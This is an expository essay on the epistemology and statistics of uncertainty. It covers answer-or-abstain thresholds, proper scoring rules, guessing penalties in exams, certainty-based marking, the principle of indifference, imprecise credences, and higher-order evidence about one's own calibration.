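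A test-taker who must answer a fixed number of questions only needs to know which of her answers are more likely to be right. A second student might be overconfident and give the three groups of answers credences of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.8. She ranks them in the same order as the first student, so if the examiner tells both to answer exactly 70 questions, they do equally well. But if the examiner announces a penalty of 3 and lets them choose which questions to answer, the second student answers everything, because all her credences exceed 0.75, and scores −16 instead of 38. Applying a threshold correctly therefore requires calibration near the threshold as well as a good ranking.

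### Believing truths and avoiding errors

Philosophers reached the same rule by asking when to believe something. William James's two commandments, to know the truth and to avoid error, conflict whenever evidence is incomplete, and L is how much worse it is to believe a falsehood than to miss a truth. James thought that evidence cannot settle the value of L and that people's temperaments settle it for them. On this reading, Clifford's refusal to believe on insufficient evidence amounts to choosing a very large L, while James would accept a smaller one.

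Theories of *epistemic utility* make this precise by assigning values to true and false beliefs, as an examiner assigns points to answers. Suspending judgment corresponds to leaving a question blank.

Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), added a third consideration. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could stop at believing that the stranger was born on one of the 365 dates, so Levi also valued information. In a simple version of his theory, accepting an answer is worth 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, plus q times the share of the possibilities that it rules out, where q is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a bolder inquirer. Keeping a possibility in the answer raises the chance of being right by that possibility's probability and lowers the value of the information by q/n, where n is the number of possibilities. The inquirer should therefore rule out every possibility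 whose probability is below q/n.

At the boldest setting, q = 1, the passer-by with no evidence about a birthday suspends judgment completely. Every date has a probability of exactly 1/365, so he rules none out. After the friend's remark he rules out only the dates outside autumn, so Levi's rule leads him to the vaguer answer that an honest speaker would give. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is to accept a claim when its probability exceeds 1 − q/2. Values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for q give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the same thresholds that penalties of 1, 3 and 9 produce.

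In *Dr. Truthlove*, Kenny Easwaran (2016) considers someone who only wants to have true beliefs and avoid false ones, leaving out the value of information. If a true belief is worth R and a false one loses W, this person should believe a claim when its probability exceeds W/(R + W), which is L/(1 + L) when R is 1 and W is L. Easwaran requires W to be at least as large as R. Otherwise the threshold would be below 0.5, and someone who thought a coin was fair would have to believe both that it will land heads and that it won't. He also suggests that beliefs might be the basic attitudes, and that probabilities might just be a convenient way to describe someone who manages their beliefs well.

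In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019), Kevin Dorst uses a similar argument to defend the *Lockean thesis*, that a person should believe whatever she is sufficiently confident of. In his version, the confidence required can vary with the claim and the context, just as an examiner may set different penalties for different questions.

This view runs into the lottery paradox. With L at 99, the threshold is 0.99, and the passer-by's credence against each date is 364/365, or about 0.997. He should therefore believe of every date that it is not the birthday, even though he knows that one of them is. His 364 true beliefs and one false one are worth 364 − 99, or 265, compared with 0 for suspending judgment about all of them. Critics take the contradiction as a reason to reject the threshold rule. But to be consistent, he would have to give up at least one of these beliefs, and he has no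 way to tell which is false. If the aim is to have true beliefs and few false ones, the score of 265 seems a good reason to accept the contradiction.

In papers published from 2013 on, Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgment is an attitude toward a question, not merely the absence of belief. Someone who has never wondered whether the galaxy has an even number of stars has no belief about it, but she hasn't suspended judgment either. Friedman also denies that suspending judgment is the same as having a middling credence. Someone with no evidence about ten unrelated claims might give each a credence of 0.5, which makes his credence that all ten are true about 0.001. Friedman thinks that if he may suspend judgment about each claim, he may also suspend judgment about whether all ten are true, even though 0.001 is far from the middle.

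A Lockean would answer that he should disbelieve that all ten are true, as he would disbelieve that ten fair coins will all land heads. This is convincing for coins, whose chances he knows, but less so if the 0.5 only means he has no idea. Friedman's other point holds either way. It also applies to exams, since a student may leave a question blank because they considered it and couldn't decide, or because they ran out of time.

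### From thresholds to the Brier score

An examiner learns little about a student's credence from a single threshold. With t at 0.75, a student who is 76% sure and one who is 99% sure both answer. The examiner can learn more by repeating the question at different thresholds. If a student answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but not at 0.9, her credence is probably between 0.75 and 0.9. Moon points out that if she declines at 0.5 but answers at 0.75, she can't be applying the rule to a fixed credence.

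Randomizing the credit for a blank leads back to the Brier score. The examiner asks the student for her answer and her confidence c, then draws a threshold t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If c is greater than t, her answer counts, and she gets 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Otherwise the examiner treats the question as a blank and gives her t points.

Let y be 1 if her answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Her answer counts with probability c, which contributes cy to her expected score. The payments for blanks contribute the integral of t from c to 1, which is (1 − c²)/2. The total is

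cy + (1 − c²)/2

Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the same expression can take the form

1/2 + y/2 − (y − c)²/2

The last term, half her Brier score, is the only one that depends on the confidence she states, so she has the same reason to be honest as under the Brier score. With a stated confidence of 0.8, she averages 0.98 points if she is right and 0.18 if she is wrong. The procedure closely resembles Karni's choice between a bet and a lottery.

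The term y/2 gives credit for a correct answer, which matters when the student chooses her own answer. Under the Brier score alone, she could name a birthday she knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. With the credit, a student who honestly reports her credence p in her answer expects a score of 1/2 + p²/2. This increases with p, so she does best by giving the answer she thinks most likely and stating how likely she thinks it is.

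The average score depends on the choice of weights. If the examiner deducts L points for errors instead of giving credit for blanks, and still draws t uniformly, the average score is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This rule is also strictly proper, but like the logarithmic score it makes the loss infinite for someone who is certain and wrong, because the very large penalties at thresholds near 1 dominate the average.

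The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of threshold scores like these, apart from terms that the forecaster's report doesn't affect. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 has about 25 times the weight of one at 0.5. The weight at each threshold is also how sharply the rule's convex curve bends there.

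Schervish's theorem implies that choosing between proper rules means choosing how much weight to give each decision threshold. A forecaster with a good Brier score is useful on average to people whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A surgeon who operates only if a diagnosis is at least 95% certain should care much more about errors near that threshold, and could reasonably choose a rule that puts most of its weight there.

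### Leaving the threshold to the listener

A speaker who abstains when she is unsure has to choose one threshold for all her listeners, although their stakes may differ. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 in a date for a stranger's birthday, and two listeners would each gain 1 point from the right date. The first wants to send a card and would lose 1 point from a wrong date. The second is filling in an official form and would lose 9. If her threshold is 0.75, she names the date, and the second listener, who takes her at her word, can expect to lose 1 point. If her threshold is 0.9, she says "I don't know", and the first listener misses an expected gain of 0.6 points.

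If she says "30 September, with a probability of 0.8", the first listener can use the date and the second can look for a better source. Neither side needs to know the other's threshold. Stating a probability is therefore better than abstaining when listeners have different stakes, provided the number is honest and calibrated.

That condition is demanding because a stated probability must be right wherever a listener's threshold might lie, while abstaining only requires the speaker to judge correctly which side of one threshold her credence is on. A stated 0.8 from someone who is right half the time would mislead both listeners. Abstaining also suits a listener who has no use for a number, such as a driver asking whether to turn left. When the speaker knows the stakes and they are the same for everyone, her "I don't know" is enough for listeners to decide whether to act on her answer.

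### Penalties for guessing in exams

Schools and testing agencies have tried to discourage guessing for generations. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, worked out the best strategies for students under six scoring procedures, in research that the U.S. military funded. The usual method, called *formula scoring*, deducts 1/(k − 1) of a point for a wrong answer when a question has k options. A random guess then has an expected score of

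1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0

Putting this penalty into the threshold formula gives t = 1/k. On the Turkish university entrance exam, which VoxEU describes, each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, so the threshold is only 0.2. A threshold of 0.75 would require a penalty of 3 points, twelve times as large.

Under such a rule, a student who wants the highest expected score has no reason to leave a blank. Her best answer always has at least a 1/k probability of being correct, so answering is never worse on average than abstaining, and it is better whenever she considers some options more likely than others. If she can rule out one of five options, a guess among the other four earns 0.0625 points on average.

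David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel made this criticism in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993). Exams with formula scoring usually come with instructions that discourage guessing, although the formula never makes guessing a worse choice than skipping a question. They found it very hard to write adequate instructions for students who misjudge their own uncertainty or who want something other than the highest expected score. For example, a student who is sure she has just enough points to pass should stop answering, because a wrong answer could make her fail, while a student who is one point short should guess even when the odds are poor. Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommended counting only right answers, which makes it best for everyone to answer every question.

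Their recommendation makes sense for ranking students. If everyone answers every question, a fixed penalty doesn't change the ranking, because each student's score still rises linearly with her number of right answers. The penalty affects the ranking only when students leave questions blank, and how many they leave blank depends partly on how bold they are. But counting right answers doesn't measure what students think they know. That may be acceptable in a history exam, where no one will act on an individual answer, but it is a worse idea in medical training, because patients need doctors who notice their own uncertainty.

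Willingness to guess differs between groups of students. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Katherine Baldiga tested this with practice questions from an American history exam. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for a wrong answer, but when there was a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men. Baldiga found no difference between them in knowledge or confidence, and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

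A student who dislikes risk can reasonably leave questions blank. If she guesses among four remaining options on 20 questions, with a penalty of a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, she expects to gain 1.25 points. But she has a 23% chance of scoring lower than if she had left them all blank. If she does leave them blank, the examiner can't tell her blanks from those of a student with a lower credence.

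Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entry exam in 2015. Baldiga, who later published as Coffman, studied the effect on men and women with Klinowski in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020). Women had skipped more questions than men, and the reform reduced that gap. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high-performing students. The exam records alone don't show why women had skipped more questions, but the laboratory results suggest that dislike of risk was only part of the reason.

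Akyol, Key and Krishna reached a more favorable conclusion about penalties from the Turkish data. They estimated that women and high-ability students were significantly more risk averse, but that this had only a small effect on scores. Penalties also reduce guessing, which makes scores noisier, so they thought the gain in precision justified keeping them. Coffman and Klinowski's Chilean result is stronger evidence that a penalty can affect who gets the top scores, because they observed what happened when the rule changed, while the Turkish estimate depends on a model of how students decide. The effect could well be smaller in Turkey, though.

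Some exams reduce the need for blanks by letting students express partial knowledge. In *elimination testing*, students mark the options they believe are wrong instead of choosing one that is right, much as someone unsure of an exact date might answer "sometime in autumn". *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compares this method with ordinary penalties for wrong answers. It reports that the percentage of students who left at least one question blank was 28.3% lower on average with elimination testing, but that average grades did not rise.

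### Certainty-based marking

Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed *certainty-based marking*, in which a student gives an answer and chooses one of three levels of certainty. A question left blank scores zero.

| Certainty level | If right | If wrong | Expected score at a credence of 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
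| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 1 point if the answer is right and subtracts 2 if it is wrong. This is the original answer-or-blank choice with L = 2, so it is worthwhile above a credence of 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds another point or subtracts another 4, which is worthwhile above 0.8. Including the answer at level 1, the scheme amounts to three threshold tests on the same question, with penalties of 0, 2 and 4. It is a small example of Schervish's theorem, with all the weight on three thresholds. Like any rule that puts no weight on some intervals of thresholds, it is proper but not strictly proper, so a student who is 85% sure and one who is 99% sure both do best by choosing level 3.

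Under this scheme a student never does better by leaving a blank, since a wrong answer at level 1 loses no points. She admits ignorance by choosing that level, and the examiner still learns her best guess. If she is 50% sure but claims high certainty by choosing level 3, she scores 2 points less on average than she would at level 1.

Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes multiple-choice exams in which students give a probability for every option and the examiner scores these probabilities with a strictly proper rule. A student who has narrowed five options to two can show this, for example by giving each of the two a probability of 0.5.

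Asking test-takers for their confidence can also change who appears to know most. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy* (2021) uses Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning with visual patterns. Women have tended to do worse than men on this test when researchers count right answers, but they did much better than men when test-takers could state their confidence and had a proper incentive to be honest. An earlier experiment, cited in *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, found a smaller change in the same direction. Male first-year students had an advantage on multiple-choice questions without penalties, but the difference was no longer significant when students also rated their confidence. Unlike a count of right answers, these scores also measure how well people can tell what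 they know from what they are guessing.

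## Whether one probability can express complete ignorance

Every scoring rule described so far takes one probability for each possible answer. A student who has narrowed a question down to two options can easily supply these probabilities, but someone who knows nothing may wonder which to give, and whether any single number can honestly express their ignorance.

The traditional answer is the *principle of indifference*. If an agent has no more reason to believe one of n possibilities than any other, it should give each a credence of 1/n, as the passer-by did with the 365 dates. *Maximum entropy* extends this to agents with some evidence. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its credence. For credences p₁ to pₙ it is

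−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Williamson interprets his norm of equivocation to mean that an agent should adopt the credences with the highest entropy among those her evidence allows. If a quiz player has no evidence about which of four options is right, she should give each a credence of 0.25. These credences have an entropy of 1.39, while credences of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94. If she learns that option A is right on 40% of such questions, she should give A 0.4 and each of the others 0.2.

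### The argument from caution

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that an agent with no evidence risks more inaccuracy than it needs to unless it splits its probability evenly among the possibilities. This would give a reason for the even split beyond its apparent fairness, which alone doesn't make it rational.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an even split over the same four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 whichever option is right. Credences of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.12 if the favored option is right and 1.32 if any other is. Every uneven split scores worse than 0.75 for at least one option, because its average score over the four options is above 0.75. If S is the sum of the squared credences, the score when option i is right is 1 − 2pᵢ + S, which averages 0.5 + S over the four options. S is smallest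 for the even split, at 0.25.

The calculation is correct, but it persuades only someone who judges credences by their worst result. Someone willing to take more risk might reply that her uneven credences could score 0.12, and James would presumably have agreed with her. The argument also works only if the measure treats errors in both directions alike. Under the strictly proper rule that averages over error penalties, where higher is better, a confidence of 0.5 risks a score of −0.19, while a confidence of 0 scores 0 whether the claim is true or false. Under that rule, a cautious agent with no evidence about a claim would have to be certain that it is false.

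Wayne Myrvold objects in *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) that the recommended credences make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose someone is about to see ten tosses of a strange coin and gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences the same credence. After nine heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they are still equally probable. Her credence in a tenth head is therefore 1/2, as it was at the start. Pettigrew also considered a less cautious standard that weighs the best result against the worst, but Myrvold found that it allows only some learning, and not of the kind one would expect. In his later book, *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), Pettigrew accepts that such priors are permissible, despite their unwelcome consequences, but no longer holds that reason requires them. This avoids the absurdity of requiring credences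 that prevent learning, but it also gives up the claim that everyone without evidence must start with an even split.

### The cube factory

The person watching the coin would have learned from the nine heads if she had spread her credence evenly over the coin's possible chances of heads, as in the rule of succession. Her actual credence was also spread evenly, but over something else.

The best-known example of this difficulty comes from Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). In the version that Wolfgang Schwarz gives in *Simplicity and indifference*, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nobody knows anything else about them. If we spread our credence evenly, we get incompatible probabilities that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm, depending on which quantity we spread it over. The probability is 1/2 if we use side length and 1/4 if we use the area of a face.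 It is 1/8 if we use volume, because the cubes have volumes of up to 8 cm³ and a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cm³.

Pettigrew's argument doesn't determine whether to divide the possibilities by a cube's side length or by its volume. A cautious agent who considers two ranges of side length will give each a probability of 1/2, and one who considers eight ranges of volume will give each 1/8.

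Williamson replies that the choice of language encodes some of our evidence. If the factory has a dial marked in centimeters, we have a reason to think in terms of length. This is a good reply where such evidence exists, but someone who has it is not completely ignorant. The philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to find any suitable language for this case, because nothing in it suggests a list of equally likely next objects.

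Calling one quantity the natural one doesn't solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses pairs of inverse quantities that describe the same thing, such as how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls. If the time is between 1 and 2 hours, an even spread over time gives a probability of 1/2 that it is under 1.5 hours, while an even spread over its inverse gives 2/3. A climate scientist who knows nothing about either quantity has no obvious reason to spread probability evenly over one rather than the other.

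John Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. On his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in an uncertain outcome as in any of its parts. She is as ignorant about whether a cube's side is at most 1 cm as about whether it is at most half a centimeter. Probabilities can't behave like this, because if two incompatible outcomes each had the same probability as the claim that one or the other occurs, that probability would have to be zero. Norton's conclusion seems right, although anyone who has to price a bet on the next cube still needs a number.

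### Two coins with the same credence

A more familiar example, with two coins, avoids the cube factory's problem of choosing a scale for the answer. An agent knows that one coin is fair. She doesn't know the other coin's bias, so she starts with a uniform prior over its chance of heads. Her credence that the next toss will land heads starts at 1/2 for both coins, but seeing the results of tosses can change it only for the second.

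| Tosses seen so far | Credence in heads, coin known to be fair | Credence in heads, coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 head | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 10 heads | 0.5 | 0.917 |
| 50 heads and 50 tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 51 heads and 50 tails | 0.5 | 0.505 |

After ten heads in a row, the credence that the unknown coin will land heads next is 11/12. After a hundred tosses split evenly between heads and tails, it is 1/2 again, as it was before the first toss, but another head now hardly changes it. The *weight* of the evidence, as John Maynard Keynes called it, has increased. In 1921 he wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

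Some Bayesians hold that a rational agent has a single credence in each claim. They say that the weight of her evidence affects how easily new evidence would change that credence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls resistance to such change *resiliency*. On this view, a credence of 0.5 doesn't by itself show how much someone knows. If she adds that seeing one coin toss land heads would raise her credence in heads to 0.67, she shows that she has little evidence about the coin.

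The answer explains the difference between the coins, but it requires her to know how quickly she should learn. Someone who thinks the unknown coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, also starts at 0.5 but moves to 1 after a single head. Someone who reasons as if she had seen 50 heads and 50 tails moves only to 0.545 after ten heads. A person who knows nothing about the coin has no evidence about which response is appropriate.

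Resiliency also doesn't explain a common pair of preferences in a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of credences makes both choices best. If red is more probable than blue, then "red or yellow" is more probable than "blue or yellow", because yellow adds the same probability to each. How easily the credences would change makes no difference to a bet on the next draw.

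This preference probably does not count against single credences, because a common preference may still be a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people act as if the experimenter might rig the urn, which would be sensible in most real bets. Some experiments have also found the preference to be less common than philosophers usually assume.

### The case for imprecise credences

James Joyce, who argued from accuracy that credences should be coherent, also thinks they should sometimes be imprecise. Miriam Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, explains his position with a mystery coin. People know only that its chance of heads lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce says a person with a credence of 0.5 acts "as if he has some reason to rule out those possibilities" where the chance is not 0.5, and should instead hold a set of credences that includes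 every value from 0.05 to 0.95.

As stated, the charge is unfair to someone whose 0.5 averages all the possible chances, since she rules none of them out. But she needs a credence in each chance to calculate that average. With a uniform prior, for instance, she is exactly as confident that the chance is above 0.5 as below it, and she has no evidence for that either.

Philosophers often compare the set to a committee. Each member has a single credence in every claim and updates by Bayes' theorem. The agent is more confident of one claim than another only if all the members are. For the coin known to be fair, every member says 0.5. For the mystery coin they disagree. The agent would pay at most $5 for a $100 ticket on heads and would sell one only for $95 or more, and at prices in between she can decline to trade. A person with a single credence finds at least one side of a bet acceptable at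 any price, so she can't suspend judgment in this sense.

The width of the range is only a rough guide to how little evidence the agent has. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range may be wide even though the agent has plenty of evidence.

Imprecise credences also make decisions harder. Elga imagines someone who is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin that might have any bias. One bet wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Taken separately, each has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so she may refuse both. But accepting both would have earned her $5 for certain. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both bets, but acknowledged in an erratum that others had found a type of rule that does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that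 type of rule has counterintuitive results in other problems. Elga's example therefore raises a problem about how to act on imprecise credences, but it does not settle whether the evidence supports a narrower opinion.

### Evidence that widens the range

Roger White raised a different objection in 2010. Suppose you know nothing about whether some claim X is true. Someone who does know paints over the markings on a fair coin so you can't tell heads from tails. She then writes "X" on one side and "not-X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. She tosses the coin in front of you, and it lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

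Before the toss your credence was 0.5. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. If your credence in X is the whole range from 0 to 1, your credence in heads becomes that whole range too. The same thing happens if the coin lands with "not-X" up. Philosophers call this widening *dilation*. White finds it absurd, since you learn nothing about the toss from the inscription unless you have some idea whether X is true. He also argues that you could foresee the change before the toss, and so should have had the wide range from the start.

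The committee helps explain dilation. A member whose credence in X is 0.9 raises their credence in heads to 0.9 if "X" comes up and lowers it to 0.1 if "not-X" does. This is right because someone who is nearly sure of X should take the word "X" as strong evidence of heads. The member's expected credence in heads is still 0.5, and the same is true of every other member. The range widens because the members disagree about which way the evidence points. The two outcomes also lead to different sets of credences, even though the range for heads is the same. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that evidence can leave agents less opinionated under a much broader class of theories, so the effect is not limited to imprecise credences.

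These replies answer the charge of absurdity better than they answer a practical worry. Before seeing the coin, you would pay $40 for a $100 ticket on heads, with an expected profit of $10. Afterwards, its expected value could be anywhere from $0 to $100, and you might turn it down. You could then have a reason to avoid free evidence, which Good's theorem rules out for an agent with a single credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Bradley and Steele that part of the theorem survives.

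### Ranges that never narrow

A set that covers every credence from 0 to 1 has a more serious defect, because ordinary evidence can't narrow it. Suppose the evidence is ten times as probable if a claim is true as if it is false. A credence of 0.5 rises to 0.91, but 1/11 rises only to 0.5, and 0.001 stays below 0.01. Every value between 0 and 1 is reached from some starting credence, so the range is the same as before. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

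Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to establish the study of imprecise probabilities, did not think this was a problem. He thought we should expect no conclusions from a prior that contains no information, and he recommended ranges that stop just short of 0 and 1. With a range from 0.01 to 0.99, evidence that favors a claim by 1,000 to 1 raises the lower end to 0.91. Susanna Rinard goes further, concluding that the widest possible range is never a legitimate state of opinion. But an agent with no evidence has no more reason to stop at 0.01 than at 0.0001, from which the same evidence would raise the lower end only to 0.09.

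A better remedy is to restrict how the committee members respond to evidence. Suppose each reasons as if she had already seen two tosses of the coin, but they disagree about how many of these were heads, with any number between 0 and 2 allowed, including fractions. After s heads in n tosses, their credences in heads on the next toss run from

s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2)

Before any tosses, the agent's probabilities for heads on the next toss range from 0 to 1. After ten heads in ten tosses they range from 0.83 to 1, and after 50 heads in 100 tosses, from 0.49 to 0.51. The agent starts with no opinion about the next toss and still learns. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Seamus Bradley (2022) argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences, and that they can also solve van Fraassen's puzzle.

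The trouble is that this result depends on the choice of two imaginary tosses. If the members reasoned as if they had seen 20 tosses, ten real heads would leave a range from 0.33 to 1. If the committee included members with every number of imaginary tosses, the range would stay between 0 and 1 however many real tosses they saw. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that this problem generally affects people who want the set to contain every credence function compatible with the evidence. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, imprecise reasoners seem either unable to narrow their range or able to narrow it only by means that the evidence doesn't support.

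A set of credences therefore has the advantage that, unlike a single credence, it can avoid taking a position on the next toss. But the reasoner must still decide, without evidence, how fast to learn. Because of dilation and inertia, Nicholas Smith (2022) prefers a third model, *belief functions*, in which the degrees of belief in a claim and its denial may add up to less than 1. The remainder expresses how much the evidence leaves open.

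### Why scoring rules don't fit

Under a strictly proper scoring rule for ranges, a person whose range is 0.2 to 0.8 would do best by reporting exactly that range. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that, under some natural conditions, no such rule exists for reports of a lower and an upper probability. The conditions are that the score must be a real number that changes continuously with the report, and that an agent with a single credence must judge reports by their expected score.

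In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a more general version that doesn't require anyone to maximize an expected score. They show that the following six assumptions are inconsistent.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | Belief states are sets of numbers between 0 and 1, including all the intervals |
| Quantifiability | A single number measures how inaccurate a belief state is |
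| Extensionality | That number depends only on the belief state and on whether the claim is true |
| Continuity | Similar intervals have similar scores |
| Admissibility | An agent who regards one state as rational must also accept any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth is |
| Strict immodesty | A rational agent regards only its own belief state as rational |

The proof relies on an interval having two ends. The possible intervals therefore fill an area, while scores lie along a line, and no continuous rule can give every point in an area a different number. So two intervals, I and J, must have the same score if the claim is true. One of them, say J, scores at least as well as the other if the claim is false. J is then at least as accurate as I in both cases, so by admissibility an agent who holds I must regard J as rational too, which contradicts strict immodesty. Allowing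 infinite scores doesn't avoid the contradiction, and neither does allowing a few jumps, since the scores would have to jump almost everywhere.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would replace strict immodesty with the weaker requirement that a rational agent regard its own state as rational, even if it regards other states as rational too. They also assume that a state is not rational if some other state is more accurate whatever the truth is, and they add three conditions about closeness to the truth. If every credence in one set is closer to the truth than every credence in another, the closer set is more accurate. Adding credences that are all further from the truth than the existing ones never makes a set more accurate, and adding credences that are all at least as close never makes it less accurate. If quantifiability, extensionality and continuity also hold, every set must have the same score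 as some single credence within its range. For example, a rule might give the range from 0 to 1 the same score as 0.5. A person who cares only about her score would then have no reason to report the range instead of 0.5.

Schoenfield reaches a similar conclusion without assuming strict immodesty, or continuity for imprecise states. She measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and assumes that, for single credences, the measure is continuous and assigns 0 to complete error and 1 to complete truth. She also assumes that no coherent state, precise or imprecise, has an alternative that is more accurate in one case and no less accurate in any. As a credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads rises continuously from 0 to 1, so for any set of credences, some single credence is equally accurate in that case. If the two differed in accuracy when the coin lands tails, the less accurate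 one would have an alternative of the kind she rules out, so they must be equally accurate there too.

Schoenfield argues that if accuracy is the only source of rational requirements, nobody is required to have an imprecise credence about the mystery coin, because some single credence is sure to be just as accurate. She extends the argument to measures of accuracy that aren't numerical. People who still think imprecision is required must therefore accept that some rational requirements don't come from accuracy.

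Joyce avoids the six-assumption theorem by rejecting quantifiability, the assumption that inaccuracy can be expressed as a single number, for imprecise states. If a claim is true, the inaccuracy of a range from 1/3 to 2/3 would then be a range from 0.11 to 0.44 on the Brier score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler answer that this would undermine the accuracy arguments for coherence, which rely on numerical scores. They think imprecision was never about accuracy. A historian and someone who believes that all nineteenth-century presidents had mutton chops are equally accurate about Chester Arthur's whiskers, but the historian has much better evidence. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler seem right, because a range is supposed to show how good someone's evidence is, and a score based only on her opinion and the outcome doesn't measure that.

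Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that the conventional accuracy measures also make it rational to switch back and forth between a single credence and a range, even without new evidence. Their alternative, which builds on a theory of educated guesses, always forbids an arbitrary move from a single credence to a range but sometimes allows the reverse.

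*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) changes the test by including a decision-maker, who must combine the members of a range somehow, for instance by averaging them, before acting on it. If the forecaster knows the rule for combining them, she can apply it to her own range to judge how well she will score. One fixed rule is not enough, because a decision-maker who always takes the midpoint reduces both 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.5. But suppose the decision-maker chooses at random between the midpoint and the point a quarter of the way up, which is 0.35 for the wider range and 0.45 for the narrower. The forecaster then does best under the Brier score only by reporting both ends of her range correctly. The paper shows that randomizing over such rules makes honest reporting possible in general. However, the forecaster must be willing to judge her prospects by the decision-maker's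 rules, even though her own evidence gives her no reason to favor any of them.

Researchers have also adapted calibration to ranges of probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a record as calibrated if the number of events is at least the sum of the lower probabilities and at most the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.2 to 0.35 on each of 100 days passes if it rains on 20 to 35 of them. A forecaster who says "between 0 and 1" every day always passes, so anyone using this test needs another way to reward forecasters for narrowing their ranges when they have the evidence.

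## Whether a reasoner can doubt its own calibration

So far the uncertainty has been about the world, but a reasoner may also have grounds to doubt itself. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, describes a pilot, Aisha, who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials, gauges and maps support one answer with a probability of 0.99. After a complicated calculation she concludes, correctly, that they support "enough". Then she notices that she is flying at an altitude where pilots risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time.

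The instrument readings are Aisha's *first-order evidence* about the fuel. The altitude is *higher-order evidence* about whether she has reasoned well from the readings. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* gives a more everyday case, in which a detective identifies a murderer and is then reminded that she hasn't slept for days. *Calibrationists* hold that a reasoner's credence in her conclusion should match her expected reliability in her situation, so Aisha's credence should drop to 0.5 even though her arithmetic was perfect. *Steadfasters* hold that it should stay at 0.99, because a lack of oxygen doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank.

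### Matching credence to reliability

Roger White discussed a rule of the first kind in 2009 but did not defend it. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz present the rule as requiring an agent who draws a conclusion to give it a credence equal to her prior expected reliability on the question. If she isn't sure how reliable she is, she takes a probability-weighted average. Suppose Aisha thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she is hypoxic and right half the time, and a 0.2 chance that she is unaffected and right 99% of the time. Her expected reliability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.6.

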